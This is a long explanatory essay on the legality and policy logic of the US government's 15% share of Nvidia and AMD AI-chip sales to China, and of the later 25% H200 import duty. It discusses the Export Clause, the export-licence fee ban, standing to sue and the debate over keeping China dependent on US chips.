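# Martin Chorzempa and the 15% US Government Share of Nvidia's H20 Sales to China

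## The August 2025 deal and the questions Chorzempa took up

In August 2025 two American chip designers, Nvidia and Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), agreed to pay the US government 15% of their revenue from certain artificial intelligence chips sold to China. In exchange the government would grant the export licences they needed to ship the chips. The public learned of the arrangement from press reports and President Donald Trump's remarks at a news conference. Three months later the government had still published no regulation setting out the terms. Martin Chorzempa, a senior fellow at the Peterson Institute for International Economics in Washington, analysed whether the arrangement was legal and whether it made sense as policy.

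### The H20 and the licence it needs

The H20 is an Nvidia processor for AI work in data centres, created because of US export controls. In October 2022, under President Joe Biden, the Commerce Department cut China off from high-end AI chips such as Nvidia's A100 to keep that processing power away from the Chinese military and surveillance agencies. A year later, the department extended the rules to more processors. According to Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*, American vendors could then either apply for a special licence or reduce a chip's performance before shipping it. Nvidia took the second option with the H20.

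The Biden administration did not treat this as evasion. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said publicly that American firms "can, will and should sell AI chips" of the weaker kind. People who follow export controls were not surprised either. Companies had designed products up to a control limit before, according to *Smart Decision or Big Shakedown?*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington.

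The H20 has about 15% of the computing power of the H100, a high-end Nvidia chip that the rules keep out of China, according to American Action Forum's *Trump’s Political Tax on Nvidia Chips to China*. That figure matches the 15% payment only by coincidence. The deal also covers the MI308, AMD's counterpart to the H20.

An export licence is government permission to sell a controlled product to a given foreign destination. For goods with both civilian and military uses, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, issues these licences under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). Normally, a company applies to BIS and describes the product, the buyer and the intended use. BIS reviews what the buyer might do with the product, consulting other departments, chiefly Defense, State and Energy, and then approves the sale, approves it with conditions or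 refuses it.

BIS can require a licence by publishing a rule that binds every exporter, or by sending a single company an "is-informed" letter saying that a particular product now needs one. Export Compliance Daily (2025), a trade publication, noted that Nvidia and AMD both received such letters in the spring of 2025. So the restriction on the H20 reached Nvidia privately too, although in that case BIS was using an established procedure.

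### From April to August

According to Nvidia (2025), the US government told the company on 9 April 2025 that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. The government cited the risk that the chips would be used in or diverted to a Chinese supercomputer, and said the requirement would last indefinitely, according to Mobile World Live's report on Nvidia's stock market filing that month. Although Nvidia could still apply for a licence, sales stopped, and Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Sees $5.5 Billion Hit From Trump China Curbs* (2025) describes the chip as barred.

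The $5.5 billion in that headline was Nvidia's first estimate of what the requirement would cost it, including H20 stock already on hand, commitments to buy more from suppliers, and related reserves. A chip that a company has weakened for one market is hard to sell elsewhere, and Richard Windsor, who writes the industry blog Radio Free Mobile, predicted at the time that Nvidia would probably not manage it. Nvidia finally took a smaller charge of $4.5 billion in its results for the quarter to 27 April. Windsor was also slightly too pessimistic, since Nvidia sold about $650 million of H20s to one customer outside China in the following quarter. That was still far less than the $4.6 billion of H20s it had sold in the quarter when the restriction arrived.

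In July the administration reversed itself. Nvidia announced on 15 July that H20 sales to China would resume, and AMD confirmed that its application for the MI308 was under review, as Hao Wu recounts for the European think tank ECIPE. The government presented the change as part of negotiations with China over rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, according to a Reuters report in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald, *Trump's unusual Nvidia deal raises new corporate and national security risks*. This trade explanation did not address whether the supercomputer risk the government had cited in April remained.

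Officials began reviewing licence applications in late July, but the Tax Policy Center, a research group in Washington, reports that the administration held the licences back until Trump met Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on 6 August. Four days later, Lowenkron and Sasso (2025), in *Nvidia, AMD agree to pay US 15% of China chip sale revenue*, reported for Bloomberg that both companies had agreed to pay to secure their licences, citing a person familiar with the matter. The Financial Times also reported the deal. An official then confirmed the revenue-sharing terms to the Associated Press, speaking anonymously because the government had not yet announced the policy.

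On 11 August, Trump told reporters he had asked Nvidia to "pay us as a country something because I'm giving you a release". According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), the opening figure was 20%, and Trump credited Huang with negotiating it down to 15%. Trump also called the H20 "obsolete" and said China already had the equivalent under another name.

An Nvidia spokesperson would not confirm the 15% figure and said only that the company follows the rules the government sets, according to OPB's *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15% of its H20 chip sales to China* (2025), an NPR report. Trump did not mention AMD that day and AMD did not immediately answer NPR's questions, but White House officials later confirmed that the deal also applied to AMD.

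Trump's version matters for the legal argument because, in his account, the payment was the price of the licence. A government lawyer who wanted to call it a voluntary contribution, a commercial partnership or anything else would have to explain that remark away.

### What 15% comes to

The Philadelphia Inquirer worked an example from Nvidia's own numbers. Nvidia had said that without the April restriction it would have sold about $7.1 billion of H20s in a single quarter. Fifteen per cent of that is

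0.15 × $7.1 billion = $1.065 billion,

or about $1.1 billion. At the 20% Trump first asked for, the bill would have been about $1.4 billion, so Huang's bargaining was worth some $355 million a quarter at that level of sales. The $7.1 billion is a hypothetical figure. It consists of the $4.6 billion Nvidia did sell in the quarter to April plus roughly $2.5 billion that it could not ship.

The percentage applies to revenue, so the companies would owe it even on unprofitable sales. This is less of a concern for Nvidia than for most manufacturers. Its gross margin across all products was 72.4% in the quarter to July 2025, and at that margin 15% of revenue is about a fifth of gross profit. The H20's own margin may well have been different.

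### Whether anyone wrote the deal down, or paid

Nearly a week after the first reports, Fortune (2025) described the arrangement as "still theoretical", and the Commerce Department was still working out the legal details. The best evidence of what happened next comes from Nvidia's statements to investors. Securities law punishes companies that mislead shareholders, so Nvidia had reason to describe the deal more carefully than anyone at a news conference.

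On Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) on 27 August, Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, said that some of Nvidia's customers in China had received licences over the previous few weeks, but that Nvidia had not shipped any H20s under them. She said US officials had "expressed an expectation" that the government would receive 15% of the revenue from licensed H20 sales, but the government had not published a regulation to that effect. In a filing after the call, Nvidia warned that any request for a percentage of revenue could expose it to litigation, raise its costs and help competitors that had no such arrangement, Fortune (2025) reported on 28 August.

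On 10 August, the press reported an agreement between the companies and the government. Nvidia described it differently to its shareholders, as a request from officials that might lead to litigation. The two accounts are compatible, since a company can agree informally to something it does not regard as a legal obligation. But Nvidia acknowledged no rule or contract that required it to pay.

Little had changed by the autumn. In its report for the quarter to 26 October 2025, Nvidia put its revenue under the August licences at approximately $50 million, and the government had still not issued a regulation. But officials now expected "15% or more" of the revenue from licensed sales, and Nvidia referred to its licensed products in general, where Kress had spoken only of the H20. This wording left room for a higher rate and other chips, and in December Trump announced a 25% charge on the more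 powerful H200, as Vivian Dong (2026) describes in *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*.

Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, from its annual report for the year to 25 January 2026, gives the last figure for H20 revenue under the August licences, approximately $60 million. Fifteen per cent of that is $9 million, less than a hundredth of the $1.1 billion in the worked example.

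It is unclear whether Nvidia paid the $9 million. When it reported the H20 revenue, it did not report giving the government any of it, and no other evidence has emerged that settles the question. The safest reading is that, at least until November 2025, the government still only expected the 15%, and that if Nvidia ever paid, the amount was trivial for a company with $216 billion in revenue that year.

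The 15% share itself had little to do with the small total. In August Kress had thought Nvidia might ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the following quarter, which would have brought the government $300 million to $750 million, but she left those shipments out of Nvidia's forecast because of unresolved "geopolitical issues". Some of the trouble was in Beijing, where the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, had held discussions with Nvidia over fears that someone could track H20 chips and switch them off remotely. Nvidia's revenue from all products sold to customers headquartered in China fell to $3.0 billion in the quarter to October, from $8.1 billion a year earlier.

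### The two questions

The deal merits analysis for its method, although it raised at most a few million dollars. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was already presenting it in August as a model for other companies that hoped to sell sensitive technology to China, and the H200 charge soon showed that the administration meant to use the approach again.

Chorzempa already specialized in the overlap between US export controls and China's technology industry when he analyzed the legality of the 15% deal and its logic as policy. In December 2026, he argued that scrutiny of Nvidia had made tighter chip restrictions more likely, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia scrutiny shifts US debate toward tighter chip controls*. The text of his analysis of the deal was not available to consult, so the arguments that follow are those of the lawyers, economists and officials named with them, and Chorzempa may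 not share them.

The legal question is what authority the government has to take the money. The objection that drew most attention is that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Thea Kendler, a former Commerce Department official who now practises at the law firm Mayer Brown, told Export Compliance Daily that ECRA also rules out any fee in connection with a licence. She thought the legal authority "murky" even if the payments were side deals outside the licensing process. Jeannette Chu, a former senior policy adviser at BIS who is now at the National Foreign Trade Council, a business group, could not tell whether the payment was part of that process or how the usual review by several departments would apply to it. If the 15% is part of licensing, the ban on fees applies; otherwise the government needs another source of authority, and in August 2025 officials had not named one.

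The policy question would remain even if a court upheld the payment. BIS controls chips because of what a buyer could do with them, and a share of the revenue does not change what the chips can do. Three Democratic members of the House of Representatives, Sánchez, Doggett and Thompson (2025), wrote to the administration that September with the orthodox view that BIS experts should grant licences by applying technical requirements impartially, with the aim of reducing risk. Trump and his allies replied to such criticism that the public should share in the success of American companies abroad, and that China's reliance on American technology helps American innovators stay ahead. The second argument supports selling the H20 but does not justify charging the seller.

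## Whether the payment is a forbidden export tax

The constitutional objection rests on one sentence in Article I, Section 9, known as the Export Clause: "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The southern states, whose economies depended on exporting crops, wanted the clause in 1787 because they feared a northern majority in Congress would tax those exports. The clause contains no exception for small taxes or for national security.

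The argument against the Nvidia and AMD payments is that the clause forbids taxes on exports, that a charge set as a share of export revenue is a tax whatever officials call it, and that a company's agreement to pay does not make it lawful. Many people accepted this argument immediately in August 2025. "It sure looks like an export tax to me," said Kyle Handley, a professor at the University of California San Diego, in *Taking 15% Cut of Nvidia's China Sales Creates New Risks*. In the same report, the trade lawyer Jeremy Iloulian was more careful, finding it hard to tell an export tax from some other form of payment without knowing more about the agreement. That caution was reasonable, because much depends on terms that nobody had published.

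### Telling a tax from a fee

The main precedents are two Supreme Court decisions from the 1990s. *United States v. IBM* (1996) concerned a 4% federal tax on premiums paid to foreign insurers. IBM had paid the tax on insurance for goods shipped to its subsidiaries abroad, and it sought a refund. The government argued that the tax did not single out exports, and asked the Court to overrule *Thames & Mersey*, a 1915 decision that had struck down a stamp tax on marine insurance for export cargoes. The Court refused by six votes to two, holding that the Export Clause forbids a tax on exports in transit even if it treats them no worse than other goods.

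So the government could not have justified the 15% payment by showing that it was modest or even-handed. But *IBM* is little help in deciding whether a payment is a tax, because both sides in that case accepted that the levy was one.

*United States v. U.S. Shoe* (1998) is more useful. Congress had imposed a charge of 0.125% of the value of cargo passing through American ports, with the proceeds going into a fund for harbour maintenance. U.S. Shoe paid the charge on its exports and sued for a refund. The government argued that the charge was a user fee, a payment for a service the payer receives, which the Export Clause allows. The Court unanimously disagreed. A user fee has to match the payer's use of the service fairly well, and the value of a cargo is a poor measure of how much a ship uses a harbour. The ship's size and time in port would be better measures.

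The Court contrasted the harbour charge with one it had upheld as a fee in *Pace v. Burgess* (1876). Tobacco exporters in that case had to buy a stamp for each package to show that it was exempt from the domestic tobacco tax. The stamp cost the same regardless of the quantity or value of the tobacco inside, and it paid for a system that benefited the exporters.

The 15% share does worse on this test than the harbour charge did. Its rate is 120 times higher. The government would collect $1.5 million on a $10 million order and $150 million on a $1 billion order, although BIS might well spend the same number of hours on each application. The harbour charge at least paid for harbours, but nobody has named a service that the 15% would pay for. The government had traditionally issued export licences free or for a very small fee, as the former White House official Peter Harrell explained in WUGA's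 *A look at the deal to allow Nvidia chip sales to China* (2025).

How the administration chose the rate also counts against the payment. According to Gooding (2026), in *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony*, Nvidia's general counsel, Timothy Teter, later testified that Trump had been "casting around", asking what would happen if he added 5, 10, 15 or 25 per cent. Trump would not have needed to ask this if he had been trying to recover the cost of reviewing licences.

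Lower courts have since applied the same reasoning. In *Trafigura Trading v. United States*, the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit asked whether a charge depends on the quantity or value of the exports, and how closely it matches the services the government provides. Dong, a former litigator, argues that the revenue share fails both tests, and it is hard to see how it could pass. Derek Scissors of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Fortune (2025), "15% of sales revenue is about a standard a tax as it comes."

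### The ban on licence fees

Even if a court accepted that the 15% was a fee, and therefore not a tax barred by the Export Clause, the payment would violate ECRA. Section 4815(c) of that law provides that "[n]o fee may be charged" in connection with submitting, processing or considering an application for an export licence, and it has no exception for fees that merely cover costs.

The best defence is that the statute's wording covers applications, whereas the companies would owe the 15% on sales they make after the licence is issued. A judge who reads statutes narrowly might find that persuasive. Dong answers that the payment applies to the sales the licence authorises. The timing also supports this answer. The administration held back the licences until Trump and Huang met, so it demanded the money while it was still considering the applications.

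The fee ban is probably a better argument in court than the constitutional one. It does not depend on where the chips ship from, which is a weak point in the constitutional case, and a judge could accept it without deciding a constitutional question.

Challenging BIS in court is harder because ECRA exempts it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which people normally challenge federal agencies. Courts can still intervene when an agency plainly exceeds its powers and violates a specific, mandatory prohibition. Dong argues that the fee ban is such a prohibition, and points out that the plaintiffs in two earlier challenges to BIS could not identify one. A claim that BIS has violated the Constitution can proceed despite the exemption.

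### Whether an agreement cures the problem

Since the government can't defend the payment as either a tax or a fee, its obvious alternative is to call it a contract. Taxes are compulsory, but nobody had to sell H20s in China, no company is entitled to an export licence, and by Trump's account Huang bargained the price down. On this view, the government sold something it was free to withhold. A company may also give money to the Treasury voluntarily.

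When the government sells land or surplus trucks, it gives up its own property, but when it sells a licence, it only lifts a prohibition that it imposed itself. If paying to have a prohibition lifted counts as a contract, officials can turn almost any tax into a contract by first banning the activity. British judges considered a similar arrangement a century ago in *Attorney-General v Wilts United Dairies*. A wartime food regulator had licensed a dairy to buy milk on condition that it paid twopence a gallon, and the dairy had agreed in writing. The dairy then refused to pay and won, because the charge was a tax that Parliament had not authorised, and the dairy's agreement did not change that. The case does not bind American courts, but its facts are remarkably similar to those of the Nvidia deal.

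The U.S. Supreme Court applied a related rule in *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013). A Florida agency had refused a building permit unless the landowner gave up land or paid for work on public property elsewhere. The Court held that the power to refuse a permit does not let an agency demand whatever it likes in return, and that this limit also applies to demands for money. *Koontz* protects landowners against uncompensated takings, and no court has extended it to the Export Clause. But it does show that a government's power to refuse a licence does not always include the power to sell one.

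Nvidia also seems to have had no contract with the government on which the contract defence could rest. Teter testified under oath on 2 December 2026 that the administration had said it expected the 15% and that he had told it "we're not going to do that because there's no regulation, no statute". He cited both ECRA and the Constitution. He said Nvidia "didn't pay any 15 percent" on the few H20s it shipped. As the company's lawyer, he had an interest in denying that it made an unlawful payment, but his account fits what Nvidia had told investors since August 2025. Short of Treasury records, his testimony is about the best evidence there could be that Nvidia did not pay. No comparable evidence has emerged about AMD.

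### The best case for the 15%

The government's strongest argument is that the Export Clause covers articles "exported from any State", while H20s are made in Taiwan and can go to China without entering the United States. Dong, who thinks the deal is illegal, concedes that some cases suggest the clause covers only goods that leave the United States for a foreign country. The Supreme Court has not squarely decided the point. If that reading is right, the 15% payment could be a tax and still not violate the clause.

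Clark Packard of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, raised the possibility in Reason (2025) that the ban on export taxes may not apply, because Section 9 limits Congress and the president imposed this charge. He considers this a more basic problem with the separation of powers. The Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress, so a president acting without Congress has no power to tax in the first place. The Supreme Court enforced this principle in February 2026, when it struck down Trump's worldwide tariffs because the emergency powers law he had relied on did not authorise them.

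The H20's Taiwanese origin could at most help the government defeat the Export Clause claim. The government would still need a statute that allowed the charge, and the Export Control Reform Act suggests that the charge is not allowed.

### The route through the United States

Trump and Huang also haggled over the 25% charge on the H200. Huang told members of Congress in December 2026 that Trump had opened at 50%, that he had suggested 15%, and that he accepted 25% when Trump decided on it, as reported by Cameron (2026), in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*. The bargaining resembled that of August, but the legal machinery was new:

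1. BIS issued a rule on 13 January 2026 under which it considers licences for the H200 and similar or weaker chips case by case. Previously it had presumed that it would refuse them. Exporters have to make a series of technical and business certifications and, according to Mayer Brown (2026), identify their customers' remote users in certain countries.
2. The chips travel from Taiwan to the United States, although the buyer is in China.
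3. The importer owes a duty of 25% when the chips enter the country. Trump imposed it by proclamation on 14 January under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security.
4. An independent laboratory in the United States tests the chips.
5. The seller exports them to China under the BIS licence.

The proclamation exempts nearly every use of the chips inside the United States, including data centres, research, start-ups, consumer products and the public sector. The duty therefore falls only on chips bound for customers abroad, as Reason (2026) noted. In practice, those customers are in China, because a seller with a German customer has no reason to send Taiwanese chips through an American port. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, found that only two chips, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, met the criteria of both the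 BIS rule and the tariff.

Palmer (2026) reports in *Trump Hit With Explosive Claim After Secret Testimony* that Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, heard Teter testify and concluded that Trump had "designed a way to get around the Constitution" after Nvidia objected to the H20 payment. This is an opponent's inference about motive, but the redesign did supply the regulation and statute that Teter said were missing. heise online's *AI Chips for China* had already explained that the Export Clause would push the government towards an import duty based on a security review.

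The detour probably helps the government against the fee ban. Customs collects the money under a trade law, and BIS can say that it charges nothing for considering an application. Dong calls this separation formal, since companies must still pay the duty to use the licensing channel. Huang's testimony about haggling supports that view. Even so, a court would now have to look past two separate legal instruments to find a licence fee, whereas in August Trump's remarks would have been enough.

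Section 232 also poses a problem, because Trump justified the duty by America's dependence on foreign semiconductors to meet domestic demand but exempted the chips that meet that demand. A tariff meant to reduce that dependence would apply to those chips. The government would cite *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin* (1976), in which the Supreme Court read Section 232 broadly enough to allow licence fees on imported oil, but that oil was for use in the United States.

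The government may have weakened its position on the Export Clause. H200s on this route leave for China from an American state, which removes most of the geographical defence. Its remaining argument is that the duty falls on an import, before any export begins. *Cornell v. Coyne* (1904) gives this argument real support. The Court upheld a tax on cheese that a manufacturer had made for export, reasoning that goods do not escape ordinary taxes merely because someone intends to ship them abroad later. But that tax also applied to cheese sold in the home market, while the 25% duty hardly applies to domestic sales.

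Under ordinary customs law, an importer who re-exports goods can usually reclaim nearly all the duty, a refund known as drawback, because an import duty is meant to tax goods that stay in the country. The chip duty instead exempts chips that stay and raises money only if the government keeps the duty on chips that leave. A court that follows *Thames & Mersey*, in which the justices considered the insured voyage and not just the insurance policy, would have good reason to call this a tax on exporting. That outcome is not certain, since no court has ruled on an import duty structured this way.

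### Who could sue

A federal court will hear the case only if the plaintiff has standing, which requires an injury that the challenged action caused and that a ruling could remedy. A company that has paid the charge easily qualifies, and both IBM and U.S. Shoe sought refunds. Nvidia had no H20 payment to recover, and refusing to pay cost it less than a lawsuit would have.

The H200 duty gives Nvidia more to complain about, but suing would still not be worth the risk. Nvidia keeps three-quarters of the revenue after the 25% duty, on sales it could not otherwise make, and the officials it would be suing can refuse its next licence. Huang called the chance to compete in China "a big gift" and put the market at about $100 billion a year. According to Export Compliance Daily, Harrell predicted in August 2025 that Nvidia and AMD would not challenge a deal they had agreed to, but that other exporters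 would eventually sue if such charges became institutionalised.

Dong looks more widely and finds many candidates. Chipmakers that compete with Nvidia in China lose sales when Nvidia gets a licence. American cloud companies that rent computing power to Chinese customers may lose some of that business. AI developers face stronger Chinese rivals, and buyers elsewhere may wait longer or pay more for chips because factory capacity is scarce. Chinese buyers of the H200 could object to the extra cost, but they would almost certainly rather have the chips.

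States are a less obvious possibility. A company's state tax bill is roughly the state's tax rate times the company's net income times the fraction of its sales made in that state, so a federal charge that cuts net income also cuts state revenue. If a company paid $1 billion in duties and made a tenth of its sales in California, where the rate is 8.84%, the state would lose 0.0884 × $1 billion × 0.1, or about $8.8 million.

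These theories depend on opposite assumptions about what would have happened without the charge. A competitor has to show that the government would not have granted the licences unless it expected the money. Trump's remarks help show this for the H20, although the government issued the licences and Nvidia then paid nothing. California has to show that Nvidia would have received the licences anyway and kept the full revenue. Trump's remarks weaken that case, because if there would have been no licences without the charge, the deal increased Nvidia's taxable income and California gained from it.

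No lawsuit or ruling on the 15% share or the 25% chip duty had come to light by early December 2026, even though other Trump trade measures had been challenged in court. In August 2026, 25 states sued in the Court of International Trade over new duties on goods from 60 trading partners, according to Xinhua's *25 U.S. states sue Trump administration over Section 301 tariffs* (2026). California, where Nvidia and AMD have their headquarters, was one of them.

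## Whether charging for export licences makes sense as policy

In December 2026 Chorzempa discussed the chip controls in an interview, though his reported remarks do not mention the 15% share. According to EconoTimes, he said Beijing wants to build its own AI technology, but Chinese firms also need advanced chips to develop it and spread it across the economy. He thought tighter American restrictions could hurt China's AI capabilities in the short term. It is unclear how far they would also help China's own chip industry. Any case for charging for chip sales to China has to address the fact that the sales help Chinese AI developers now, and that withholding the chips leaves Chinese chipmakers a market without American competition.

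### Danger and money

Critics of the August deal usually argue that if the H20 would help the Chinese military, paying the US government 15% of the price does not make the chip safer, and that if it would not, the government has no reason to require a licence, let alone charge for one. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, said export controls "aren't bargaining chips, and they're not casino chips either". An anonymous source quoted in the Financial Times asked whether the next step was "letting Lockheed Martin sell F-35s to China for a 15% commission", according to Axios' *What investors see in the sale of AI chips to China* (2025).

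The administration took both sides of the dilemma within four months. In April it cited the danger that the H20 could be used in a Chinese supercomputer, and in August Trump called the chip obsolete.

One reply is that danger is a matter of degree. Few chips are either harmless or as dangerous as a fighter jet, and governments often accept some risk in exchange for other gains. This is a better argument for allowing the sales than for charging for them. Suppose a sale does security harm worth H to the United States and brings strategic and commercial benefits worth B. Without a charge, the government should allow the sale if B is greater than H. With a charge that raises R, it should allow the sale if B + R is greater than H. The revenue therefore changes the right decision only when the harm exceeds the benefits by less than R.

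That is a narrow band. On the $7.1 billion of quarterly H20 sales that Nvidia once thought possible, R comes to about $4.3 billion a year, or about 0.06% of federal spending. Nobody can estimate the military value of a year's chip sales that precisely. The country as a whole also gains less than R, because a payment from Nvidia to the Treasury mostly moves money between Americans. It gains only to the extent that Chinese buyers end up paying.

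A better version of the reply is that the charge is a corrective tax, like a tax on pollution, which makes the seller bear the cost of the harm. But then the rate should rise with the harm, which depends on the chip's computing power and on who uses it. The H200 has roughly the computing power of the H100, more than six times that of the H20, but the rate rose only from 15% to 25%. For the charge per chip to keep up with computing power, an H200 would have to sell for four times the price of an H20. The rate is also the same whether the buyer runs a video app or supplies the army.

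Other licence conditions are relevant to the risk. Under the rules BIS adopted in January 2026, applicants must show that Chinese buyers have compliance and screening procedures and that the exports will not reduce the supply of chips to American customers. These conditions would work equally well without a charge.

### The case for selling

The administration had a reasonable argument for allowing H20 sales to China. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in July 2025 that selling China America's "fourth best" AI chip was not material. A month later, Axios noted that the details of the accompanying rare earths deal had not fully materialised. Still, trading a chip licence for rare earths at least gets something from China, while the 15% share only brings in money from Nvidia and AMD.

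Supporters of the deal also saw it as leverage that kept the best chips out of China while letting Washington see what was being shipped, according to AIwire (2025). Their larger argument is that sales keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia. Developers who build on Nvidia's chips write their programs for its software, and moving to another supplier means rewriting and retesting much of that work. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, loses customers and the income to improve its products if Chinese developers stay with Nvidia. Huang has made this argument for years, and in December 2026 he was still warning that restrictions could give Huawei a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Huang has an enormous commercial interest in the conclusion, but people without one partly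 agree with him. CSIS's *Export Controls* blames the controls for pushing China to speed up its drive for self-sufficiency in chips.

Opponents of the sales think China's chipmakers are much further behind than this argument implies. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that a lack of advanced chips is the "central bottleneck" keeping China from overtaking the United States in AI, in testimony published by the Washington think tank FDD (2026). Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, also says the United States should not sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them.

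The two sides disagree mainly about how good Huawei is. When the White House decided to allow the H200, officials reportedly relied on a finding that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system performed as well as NVL72, an Nvidia system that uses its newer Blackwell chips. They also expected Huawei to make "a few million" of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) questioned this reasoning in a letter to Lutnick, pointing out that Huawei links ever-greater numbers of less capable chips. CloudMatrix has 384 chips and NVL72 has 72, so if the two systems perform equally, each Huawei chip has less than a fifth of the performance of an Nvidia one. Huawei can make up the difference only with more chips and more electricity, and its factories limit how many chips it can make. The committee's argument seems stronger, but it does not show that Huawei will stay behind if it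 has the Chinese market to itself.

### What the charge does to dependence

If the administration is right about dependence, it should want Chinese firms to buy as many of the permitted chips as possible, and a charge on each sale is a strange way to encourage them. Peter Harrell made this argument in TBPN Digest's *Former Biden White House official Peter Harrell* (2025), the day after the first reports of the deal. He said the levy undermines the aim of keeping China dependent because it makes American chips more expensive relative to Chinese ones.

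How much more expensive depends on the chip. Nvidia keeps 85 cents of each dollar under the August terms, so to receive the same amount per chip as before it would have to raise its price by

1 / 0.85 − 1 = 17.6%.

Futurum Group's *Will NVIDIA and AMD Pass the 15% Fee to Chinese Buyers?* predicted that Nvidia would pass the fee on because demand was high, and that AMD might be able to as well. But fully offsetting the fee would take a 17.6% price increase, and a seller that could profitably charge that much more would usually have done so already. The fee gives Nvidia no reason to raise the price of H20s it had already built and written off, because the price that maximises total revenue also maximises Nvidia's 85% share. Harrell's objection is therefore rather weak for this old stock, which the August deal first concerned.

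The argument is much stronger for the H200, which customers outside China also want. If an American cloud company will pay the full price, Nvidia has no commercial reason to sell to a Chinese one unless it receives as much after the 25% charge, which means the Chinese buyer has to pay a third more. That may suit a government that wants American customers served first, but it does not keep China dependent on American chips.

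The one situation in which a charge need not raise prices is when BIS approves fewer chips than Chinese firms want. Buyers then bid up the price, and the charge comes out of the extra profit that the government's restriction has created for the seller. This is probably the best economic argument for Trump's view that the public should share the gain, and governments auction radio spectrum for a similar reason. But it would justify an auction or a published rate, not a percentage agreed between a president and a chief executive.

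Huang's account of the bargaining over the H200 gives a fair idea of how the rate was set. He spoke to House members under oath on 1 December 2026, and the transcript came out three days later with the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). Cameron doesn't date the H200 bargaining, but Trump announced the 25% charge in December 2025, and the Taipei Times (2025) reported that he and Huang had discussed export controls on 3 December. They may well have settled the rate then or soon after.

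At the 50% Trump first wanted, a Chinese buyer would have had to pay twice as much as a buyer elsewhere for Nvidia to keep the same amount, so he is very unlikely to have chosen that rate to keep China buying American chips. Huang's counter-offer matched the August rate, so the first deal had already become the starting point for the next one, even though Nvidia had paid nothing under it.

Some people want the sales without the charge, most obviously Nvidia. Huang told the House members "we would like it to be lower", and Colette Kress said in August 2025 that "every licensed sale we make will benefit the U.S. economy", as Fortune reported. If she is right, the country gains from the sales before the government takes a share. CSIS reaches a similar position by a different argument. It lists the H200 tariff, along with industrial policy and trade bargaining, among the purposes other than national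 security for which Washington has changed the controls, and it opposes any further expansion of government intervention. Anyone who accepts the dependence argument should probably also favor the sales without the charge.

### Who gains from approval

Harrell also warned that a revenue share gives the Commerce Department a reason to approve licences for the money. But BIS officials earn no commission, and the 25% duty goes to the Treasury rather than to BIS. BIS also does not seem to be approving everything it can. Companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS approved just over 879,000 of them, about 26%, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026). Some of the rest may still have been awaiting a decision.

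But BIS answers to the president, and Trump set the rates himself. The government stands to collect more from more powerful chips. Huang told the House members that Nvidia would "of course comply" if the government asked for 25% on Blackwell chips, so Trump already knows he could charge for the next concession. Trump has also talked of the government taking a stake in Nvidia. Cameron cites a report that White House officials took the idea seriously, although Trump had not yet raised it with the company. A government that owned part of Nvidia would profit from its sales to China even without charging for export licences.

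A government that earns money by lifting export restrictions also has a reason to impose restrictions it does not need. There is no evidence that the administration restricted the H20 in April 2025 to sell the licences in August. Other companies could still reasonably worry that the government would restrict their products to raise money. Harrell thought the charge could spread to high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, and to other parts of the supply chain.

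In August 2025, it was unclear whether the deal would set a precedent. Analysts told Fortune (2025) that it was a one-off that came out of the trade talks with China. Ray Wang of the Futurum Group called the 15% an add-on, an "opportunity to raise government revenue". Within four months, the H200 charge had proved the analysts wrong and Bessent right.

Other countries could copy the idea too, as critics told AIwire. China already restricts exports of rare earths. If Beijing licensed suppliers to sell to foreign buyers in exchange for a share of the revenue, Washington would find it awkward to object.

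The effect on allies is harder to judge. The United States has asked the Netherlands and Japan to stop their companies selling advanced chipmaking equipment to China, at a cost to those companies, arguing that the sales are dangerous. If Washington lets its own companies sell for a percentage, a Dutch or Japanese minister can fairly ask why theirs should hold back. A defender of the deal could answer that the H20 was a weakened product and that allies have security reasons for keeping their controls. That answer is less convincing for the H200. The objection is a prediction about how allies will behave, and it would be stronger with an example of an ally that loosened its controls and cited the American charge.

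### What China bought

Between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS approved the sale of 879,000 chips to China, including nearly 580,000 Nvidia H200s, which looked like a commercial breakthrough. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and Tencent could each buy 150,000 chips, counting AMD chips for their subsidiaries. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), a Reuters report, lists another 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. The Pentagon lists Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD as companies with Chinese military backing, which makes the 2025 assurance about vetted customers seem unconvincing.

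Export approval did not guarantee delivery. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the government's tables, dated 11 May 2026, list the transactions as "Approved, not shipped". Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China despite holding some licences. In November 2026, it forecast revenue of about $130 billion for the following quarter, assuming no sales of data centre computing products to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

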